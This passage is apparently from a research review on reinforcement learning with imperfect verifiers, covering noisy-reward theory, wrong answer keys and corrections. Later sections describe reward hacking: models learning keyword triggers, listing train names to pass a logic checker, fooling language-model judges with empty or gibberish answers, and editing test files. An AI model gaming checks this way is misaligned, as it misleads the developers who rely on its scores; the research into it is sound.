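Rad and colleagues turn the J/σ gap into a prediction about a whole training run. Consider one prompt, and let w be the probability that the model answers it wrongly. Each update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer by an amount proportional to w(1 − w) times the advantage gap. Converting log-odds into a probability brings in a second factor of w(1 − w), because a model that is almost always right, or almost always wrong, has little probability left to shift. The result is

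$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and t is training time. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, w falls toward 0 and the model learns.
- If J is zero, w has no tendency to move either way. It only drifts with the luck of sampling.
- If J is below zero, w rises toward 1 and the model unlearns whatever it could do.

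Lowering J from 1 to 0.5 slows training but doesn't change where it ends up, hence the paper's slogan "rate, not fate". If σ stayed the same, the noisy run would need about twice as many steps.

The kind of error also affects how quickly the model improves late in training. With no false negatives, a model that is nearly always right gets almost uniform rewards, so σ is tiny and GRPO penalizes the rare mistake heavily. The remaining error then shrinks as 1/t². If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, σ never gets that small, and the error shrinks only as 1/t. Halving the error then requires doubling the total training time, instead of multiplying it by 1.4.

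If the model never solves a problem, however, w is 1 and the right-hand side of the equation is zero, so even a perfect verifier cannot help. In a fuller version of the theory, which groups responses by solution method, the correct method that starts out most common eventually displaces the other correct ones. Noise with a positive J slows that loss of variety but doesn't prevent it.

### The experiment: six verifiers on one coding task

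To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped the verdict at random, using fixed values of a and b. They used no KL penalty and trained for two passes through the data (1,410 steps), with five runs per setting. The table gives average pass@1 on 594 held-out problems. The untrained model scored about 12.8%.

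| J | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. It improved somewhat even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs.

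After 1,410 steps, the runs with a J of 0.3 were still 5 to 6 points less accurate than the clean ones. All the curves with a positive J were still rising, so the noisy runs might eventually have caught up or might have leveled off lower. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about which would happen. The distinction matters little to a developer with a fixed training budget, because a run that learns more slowly will be less accurate when the budget runs out.

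The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the σ term can explain why. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap between correct and wrong responses is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives but only 0.68 if they are all false positives. Of these two verifiers, the one with false positives gives the larger gap on problems that the model solves more than half the time. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their late-stage rates, but by those rates the verifier with no false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. A model this weak was far from the late stage on most problems.

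The theory correctly predicted that accuracy would fall at J = −0.1, but not how fast. The same calculation gives a gap of −0.20, which is much smaller in magnitude than the gap in either run with J = 0.3. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while those runs gained only 3.2 and 1.8. Part of the reason may be that the model began writing responses that exceeded the length limit. The training software scored these as zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

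The "same destination" claim also assumes that there is no KL penalty. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that with a penalty of fixed strength, random errors lower the accuracy at which GRPO settles, however long it runs. Rad and colleagues' equations give the same result. Errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty, so the trained model settles closer to the reference model.

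### Flipped rewards that did little harm

Other experiments found that models tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, which corresponds to a J of 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With half the questions flipped, J is zero and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

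Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that every test result for every response to it would be flipped. Training without flips brought the average reward on 90 held-out problems to 0.890. The result was within one point of that at every flip rate they tried up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. It was much lower at 40% and above.

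The uncertainty is larger than those differences. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A small check on graduate-level science questions gave scores of 60.4% at a flip rate of 5% and 60.3% at 30%, compared with 60.0% for clean training, but with only one run each.

Inverting a whole group is also an unusually mild form of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group without changing its size, so at a flip rate f the average advantage is exactly 1 − 2f times the clean one, and 1 − 2f is again J. When Plesner and colleagues flipped responses independently at a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B reached a best reward of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips at the same rate and 0.900 for clean training. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar gap. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

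Independent flips can be worse than inverting a whole group's verdicts. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong. If the verifier inverts all eight verdicts, the rewards are still identical, so every advantage is still zero. If it flips only one, that wrong response gets a large advantage, and the model learns only from the error. At an independent flip rate of 10%, some but not all verdicts would be flipped in more than half of these groups. The effects cancel on average, since the verifier is equally likely to flip the verdict on any of the wrong responses, but the updates become much noisier.

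Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier caused a much larger loss than flipping 30% of groups had. The two verifiers differed in both the number and the kinds of errors they made, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each difference contributed to the gap in reward.

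### Wrong labels that did lasting harm

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Shao and colleagues (2025) had trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and it scored within 5 points of a model trained on clean data on MATH-500. Those keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that 8 were correct.

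They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and both Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly wrong keys with that list. This removed the 16.4% of keys that were actually correct and left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of these found no correct keys, so almost all the remaining keys were wrong.

On this set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 points below on AIME and 8.5 points below on AMC, another high-school contest. It did no better than when the reward only checked for an answer box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. The damage was smaller with fewer wrong answer keys, averaging 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

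Real mistakes had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version and tested them on a corrected benchmark. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples.

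### Why the kind of noise matters

The two sets of results are closer in points lost than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points at a flip rate of 40%. When half the answer keys in Zhu and Kang's dataset were wrong, the five GRPO variants they tested finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data. Flipping half of the rewards at random is worse, because it stops learning altogether. The important difference between the two sets of results is whether more training would help.

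In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the verifier chose at random whether to invert a problem's rewards each time the problem came up. A problem with inverted rewards one time would probably have correct rewards the next, so over many repetitions the correct answer earned more reward than wrong ones. A wrong answer key, by contrast, rewards the same wrong answer every time.

This is easiest to see by calculating J for a single question. Suppose the model answers correctly 30% of the time, gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the answer key lists the common wrong answer as correct, the verifier rejects every correct response, so b is 1. It accepts 40 out of every 70 wrong responses, so a is 0.57. J for this question is therefore −0.57. Rad and colleagues' equation applies to one prompt at a time, and here it predicts that the model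 will give the correct answer less and less often as training continues.

Averaging J over the dataset would hide the problem. If 10% of questions had keys like this and the rest had perfect keys, the average J would be about 0.84, similar to that of an ordinary math checker.

Answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes are especially harmful because they reward answers the model already tends to give, so training does little to push it toward others. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average reward was 149% higher with these wrong keys than with the correct ones, and the model's outputs became less varied.

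By the same reasoning, many false negatives from rule-based checkers should be fairly harmless. If a checker rejects every answer to a question, right or wrong, J is 0 for that question, and the model learns nothing false from it. This fits the modest gains that Xu and colleagues got from repairing false negatives. Such errors do cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which checker failures on eight responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though some of that may reflect how hard the problems were.

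Keys that contain random numbers should also have a J close to zero, since a model will almost never match them. But when Zhu and Kang trained with random integers as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare accepted responses, so the few updates that do occur strongly reward guessing.

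Test suites for code also make persistent errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, so these false positives don't average out as random flips do when they are drawn anew each time. Even if training tolerates random flips, that is therefore poor evidence that it will tolerate a weak suite.

### Correcting for known error rates

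A developer who knows a and b can try to make the training algorithm correct for the errors. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

The backward correction replaces each observed reward r with (r − a)/J, where a is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong responses, b is the rate at which it rejects correct ones, and J = 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted response gets 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. Since the verifier accepts correct responses 80% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, their average rewards are exactly 1 and 0, respectively. The drawback is that dividing by a small J amplifies the random variation in the rewards, by a factor of ten when J is 0.1.

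Their forward correction needs only b. It gives accepted responses a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. The weights average zero for correct responses and −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. On average, the algorithm makes wrong answers less likely and has no direct effect on correct ones, which raises the share of correct answers.

Neither correction has any effect in standard GRPO. Each replaces the two reward values with two others, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as before. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of GRPO's usual advantages.

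They estimated b during training by sending a random 10% of the rule checker's rejections to TinyV, the small verifier from Xu and colleagues. Forward correction beat the uncorrected rule checker on all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points averaged over six math benchmarks. Using TinyV only to overturn wrong rejections, without the correction, lowered the average on three of the four models.

El Mansouri and colleagues apply a similar correction to learned reward models, using error rates estimated from data, and report gains of up to 6.7 points on math and 1.5 on code. In their experiments, scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points when random errors were left uncorrected, according to Gupta and Joshi. Those runs used a KL penalty and no ratio clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the errors were not the only cause of the losses.

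It isn't clear why the corrections help. If errors are random, the uncorrected reward already moves the model in the right direction on average, and J only makes the step smaller, which a higher learning rate could offset. The gains may come partly from side effects, such as no longer dividing by each group's standard deviation or restoring the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Two results suggest this. Cai and colleagues found that forward correction worked about equally well when given a value of b that was too high or too low. El Mansouri and colleagues, using known error rates, got better results from Llama-3.2-1B with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones.

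Uncorrected noise can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the training task. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on math and then gave it four general tests:

| Test | Before training | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.7 | 61.1 | 50.0 | 61.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 73.9 | 73.9 | 43.9 | 74.2 |
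| HellaSwag (common sense) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 56.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28.4 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 29.2 |

The paper's usual synthetic noise has a J of 0.7, which should only have slowed learning. The GPQA score of 19.4% is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so the model may have partly lost the ability to answer in the required form rather than forgotten the science. Training included a very weak KL penalty, with β at 0.001. These results are for one small model, and Plesner and colleagues saw nothing comparable on their coding task, though they did not test general abilities.

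Both corrections assume that errors are random. Cai and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption, in which the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for every format. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

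Wrong answer keys violate the assumption more seriously. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates on data with 50% wrong keys, and it did not consistently beat plain GRPO. On the BIRD examples, models trained with it finished 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data, and one model did worse with it than with no correction. Questions with wrong keys need the opposite of their current rewards, but the method uses a single error rate for the whole dataset and can't identify those questions, so someone has to find and fix the bad keys.

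## What happens when a model can learn to trigger the errors?

When a verifier's errors are systematic, training can teach the model to avoid them or to trigger them. Systematic false negatives usually only delay learning, because the model can switch to responses that the verifier judges correctly. Systematic false positives can stop learning early or destroy the ability that training was supposed to build. The verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of which outcome will occur.

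### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, chose a task for which a program can always compute the true reward: adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, one of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, for 500 steps with the *DAPO* version of GRPO. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Then they repeated the training with one flaw at a time added to the verifier:

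- Format false negatives: the verifier rejected correct answers if the response contained the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. A second version rejected correct answers if the response did not contain it.
- Language false negatives: it rejected correct answers if a language detector classified the response as English.
- Near-miss false positives: it accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one. The sum above equals 79.637, so it would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. A looser version used 100% instead of 10%.
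- Keyword false positives: it accepted every response that contained a chosen word, which was "Certainly" in some runs and "python" in others.

The table gives pass@1 on 500 new problems, with two kinds of random error for comparison.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly rejects half of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
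| Randomly accepts half of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct responses with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct responses without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The format false negatives did little lasting harm. The models first learned to avoid the rejected format and then learned arithmetic almost as usual, although Olmo finished 9 points short in one of the two versions.

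Even the language rule, which rejected nearly every correct response at first, only delayed learning. Qwen got around it by answering in Chinese. Olmo padded its responses with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. This kind of recovery is impossible if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

With near-miss acceptance, both models improved at first because a rough answer was enough to earn reward. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. All four responses to a question then usually scored 1, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled.

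Some of the improvement in the stalled runs may be greater consistency. Sampling the untrained Qwen model with less randomness raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. Pass@1 also understates how much of the ability to solve the problems remained. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" rule solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

### Why one keyword was so much worse

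The two keyword rules differ by a single word, but one made the models much better at the task and the other left them almost unable to do it. Egashira and colleagues read the outputs and found that each word came with a different kind of response. "Certainly" came at the start of an ordinary worked solution, which was mostly correct. "Python" came with a switch to writing code. The models could not run the code, so they made up its output. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054.

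In both cases, the verifier ended up accepting nearly everything, and after that the model could learn nothing more from it. The two cases differed in how accurate the model's new behavior was.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the usual GRPO advantage, calculated from the true reward instead of the verifier's. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse.

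If two of eight responses to a question are correct, each correct response has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or 0.96. If "python" appears in two responses and both are wrong, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

Egashira and colleagues then trained Olmo about 60 more times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. They describe four of the runs in detail:

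| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

With a verifier like this, the initial false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that contain the phrase. Most responses were wrong at first, so this rate is close to the share in the second column. The first two phrases therefore gave the verifier nearly the same initial false-positive rate, but one run reached a true reward of 0.68 and the other fell to 0.02. The phrase "reason step by" came from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over without answering.

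"Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer, and the model learned to answer correctly without it, probably because correct responses earned reward more often than the phrase did. At the start, about 15 of the 256 responses in each step would have contained the phrase, while about 40 would have been correct. "Add the first" was just as rare, but it tended to appear in correct solutions, so it spread along with them.

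In these results, the initial frequency affects whether the model picks up the habit, and the sign of the conditional advantage affects whether the habit ruins its answers. This is more accurate than Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four phrases don't fit that rule. From the lowest product to the highest, their final rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68.

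A lower error rate also did more harm with the near-miss rule. Egashira and colleagues cut the accepted range in half, so that the verifier accepted the correct answer and either slightly higher answers or slightly lower ones, but not both. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models were worse, especially Olmo. When the range extends both ways, a model that isn't sure of the exact answer does best by aiming for the middle, which is the correct answer. When it extends only upward, the model does better by aiming too high.

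### J falls as the model finds the trigger

Youden's index, J, is misleading here for the same reason as the error rate. Suppose a model works by hand in 90% of its responses and gets a fifth of those right. In the other 10% it writes Python code and is always wrong, but the verifier accepts every response that contains the word "python". Overall, 18% of responses are correct and 82% are wrong. The verifier accepts all the correct ones and 10 of every 82 wrong ones. J is therefore 0.88, about the same as for an ordinary math checker.

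The model earns reward only a fifth of the time when it works by hand, but every time when it writes code. Training can therefore push it toward code much faster than it improves its arithmetic. By the time 90% of responses are code, accuracy has fallen to 2% and J to 0.08, even though the verifier is the same. Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors would instead predict steady improvement.

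Accuracy falls in this example even though J never becomes negative. The theory fails because it assumes that all wrong responses to a question are equally likely to earn reward, but here one easily produced kind of wrong response earns as much reward as a correct one.

J can also rise during training. Under the language rule, it started close to zero because the verifier rejected nearly all responses, right or wrong. It rose once the models found a way to get correct answers accepted.

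### Flaws that went unexploited

How much harm a flaw does can depend on the model. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. It never wrote the word "python", so the rule that had ruined training for the other two models had no effect. But near-miss acceptance was worse for this model, and its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, 0.01%. They suggest that the model could already produce close answers, so rewarding those did little to push it towards exact ones.

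Some errors are hard for a model to learn to trigger. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, its false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. The exception was a range around 300, close to the length responses reached under a perfect verifier.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier. This makes sense because correct answers always earned reward, so a model that could get more than half of the problems right would earn more by solving them than by using the trick.

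The main pattern held in three repeated runs for each of the two base models and with two other training algorithms. It also held in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. But the experimenters planted all of these errors in a single arithmetic task, and the keyword rules worked every time unless they chose otherwise. Real verifiers usually have several flaws at once, some of which can be triggered only on certain questions.

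### Mixing in a perfect verifier

More training with the same flawed verifier can't be relied on to fix a plateau or a collapse, so Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect verifier for some of the steps. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Training with the "python" rule still collapsed, slightly more slowly, but using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented the collapse.

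In most cases the models kept producing the trigger anyway and learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed verifier still came to accept almost every wrong answer. From then on, it gave every response the same reward, so it had no further effect on training, while the models continued to learn arithmetic from the steps with the perfect verifier.

This is encouraging for flaws that cause a plateau, since a developer might be able to run a much better check on a tenth of the steps. It is less useful for flaws that cause a collapse, because a developer who could run a perfect verifier on half of all steps would have little need for the flawed one.

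### A logic checker that accepts lists

Models also cheat on coding tests, sometimes by altering the tests themselves. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a subtler failure in a rule-based checker that the model could not alter. In their task, the model gets descriptions of toy trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to give a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the checker applies it to the trains instead of comparing it with an answer key, and accepts it if every train gets the right direction. A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name therefore passes.

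To catch these lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and applied the same response again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

They gave 1,000 of these tasks to a range of models. On the 250 hardest, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the original check with a shortcut 184 times and found a real rule only 3% of the time. GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort used 59 shortcuts on those tasks, and the full GPT-5 used one. Over 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the tasks, where models were least likely to find a real rule. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini used none at low effort and 32 at medium effort.

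Some responses were written as general rules but named particular cars, so they were in effect lists. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may reward hiding the shortcut. Or the model may just have been following the instruction to write a rule.

None of the models classified as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, used any shortcuts. This comparison is only suggestive, because the classification of OpenAI's models is presumed and the models differ in many other ways. Two open models provide a cleaner comparison. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same setup but more RLVR, used 13.

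The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on these tasks, one against the original checker and the other against the version with renamed trains. Both copies used the standard Olmo 3 recipe, which has no KL penalty. For the copy trained against the original checker, scores under the two checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, its score from the original checker kept rising while its score under renaming leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained against the renamed version, the gap stayed near zero.

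This is a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' claim that rule-based verifiers eliminate the concern about distribution shift. The checker was a fixed rule, but it became less accurate as the model's responses changed. The example covers only one kind of task and a single small model, though, and a math checker that compares each answer with a key doesn't have this loophole. A better check fixed the problem without restricting how much the model could change.

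### Language models as verifiers

Language-model verifiers have more loopholes than rule-based ones, and a model in training can find them on its own. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the reward from the rule-based Math-Verify stayed close to the true reward throughout training, but the reward from their own fine-tuned verifier did not.

That verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. It rechecked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. Fine-tuning had made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses.

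During training, which used no KL penalty, the verifier's reward stayed close to the true reward, as estimated by GPT-4o, until about step 450. Then the verifier's reward jumped while the true reward fell steeply. The model had started to answer with a single meaningless symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these answers.

The same thing happened on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards separated at about step 400, and the best checkpoint averaged 55.5% on math benchmarks, compared with 58.7% when training used the rule-based checker alone. On general science questions, the rewards separated at about step 200. The best checkpoint there scored 35.9% on a set of graduate-level questions, below both the untrained model's 36.4% and the 41.4% reached by training with the rule-based checker.

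An xVerify model, which writes out no reasoning, held up much better. The gap between its reward and the true reward never exceeded 0.004. It had also resisted nonsense answers in tests before training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading responses more opportunity to influence the verdict.

Tests of this kind don't always predict what will happen in training. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time, not much less than the 29.5% afterward, but the model being trained never exploited the untuned version. Huang and colleagues think their model was too weak to find the flaw. Differences in the prompts may also have contributed, because in their evaluations only the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the original question.

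Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only a stock phrase that would normally introduce a solution, but the verifier kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that a single phrase eventually made up 94% of the outputs. The KL divergence, which a KL penalty is designed to limit, rose sharply at the same time.

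Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content, such as stock phrases and punctuation marks, across five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses and how well it agreed with people on ordinary ones. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
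|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Master-RM-7B (their retrained judge) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Good agreement with people did not prevent judges from accepting empty responses, because that agreement was measured on ordinary test responses, which almost always contain an attempt at an answer. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty responses about five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter one.

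Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the larger Qwen model's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked better in math, where the larger model's rate on the MATH dataset fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. On a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see such questions to mark the answers.

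The most effective fix was to retrain the judge. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model responses, cut each one off after the first sentence, labeled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judge almost never accepted an empty response, and it agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. However, Gupta and Joshi note that this defense has been tested only on fixed responses, not as a reward in training.

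Li, Wu and Liu (2026) tried a similar defense during training, according to Gupta and Joshi. With an ordinary judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model began giving empty responses, a change that became permanent within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether the model found the flaw depended largely on chance. Retraining the judge on tokens known to fool it prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. When Li, Wu and Liu searched again, they found new tokens that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

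## How do models cheat coding tests during training?

A wrong program can earn reward if the tests cover too little to catch its bugs, or if the model can alter the test harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the result. In a controlled experiment on tests that covered too little, small models earned reward for wrong programs throughout training but did not learn to write more of them. When models could alter the harness, several learned to do so in most of their responses, and some got much worse at solving the problems without cheating.

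### Tests that cover too little

Audits of test suites show how many wrong programs can pass, but not what a model learns when those tests are used to train it. Zhang studied this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using the short Python problems in MBPP. Each problem comes with about three tests, and the EvalPlus project has added about 105 more.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 of the problems. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used the extra tests. All ten ran GRPO for 400 steps with no KL penalty. Zhang then scored every trained model with the extra tests on 292 problems outside the training set.

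The runs with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, their models scored 0.20 points below the others, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points behind to 0.42 points ahead. So the weak original tests inflated the training reward without measurably harming the models.

The models learned little from either set of tests, which makes this result less reassuring. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. The interval includes a loss as large as 0.74 points, which would be about a third of the average gain.

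Some of the 8.37-point difference comes from acceptable programs that the extra tests would have rejected. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong.

Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common as training went on. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang then trained two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps and again found no growth. This result is fairly firm for the DeepSeek model, but Zhang would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points in the Llama runs.

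### Why the models did not exploit these tests

Zhang concludes that training mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made, though a model could in principle learn to write the wrong programs that a weak test suite always accepts. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and most of the recurring mistakes were at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as among the trained models'. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.

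How GRPO assigns advantages explains part of this. If a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that also passes, both get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. Wrong programs get all of the positive advantage only when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

The mistakes also had little in common. A bug that passes the three tests for one MBPP problem usually doesn't help on the next. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, a single keyword earned reward on every question, so what the model learned from one question helped on all the others.

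The models also had few chances to learn each bug. Zhang's totals imply that each step used about 16 programs, covering two problems, so each of the 250 problems came up only about three times in 400 steps. Larger training runs may also repeat each problem only a few times, which would give them some of the same protection, but not against a gap that many test suites share. For example, if few suites test large inputs, a model can earn reward across many problems with programs that are far too slow.

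A developer can find many of the weak test suites before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and flagged problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on the flagged problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Repairing the worst 18 suites would have removed about half of these cases.

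### A test file the model can edit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model can alter the tests and the alteration is easy to detect. The task uses a number game in which the player combines the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, given 6, 10, 83 and 96 and a target of 57, one solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

The model receives one file with the problem and a blank space for the answer, and another with the test. It returns both files, and the training software runs the returned test. The visible reward is 1 if that test passes, even if the model has altered it. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. Training uses the visible reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers used the true reward only to count hacks, which they defined as responses with a visible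 reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

The prompt told the models that they would earn reward only if the test passed, and it did not forbid changing the test. So hacking here means earning reward without solving the problem, not breaking an explicit rule.

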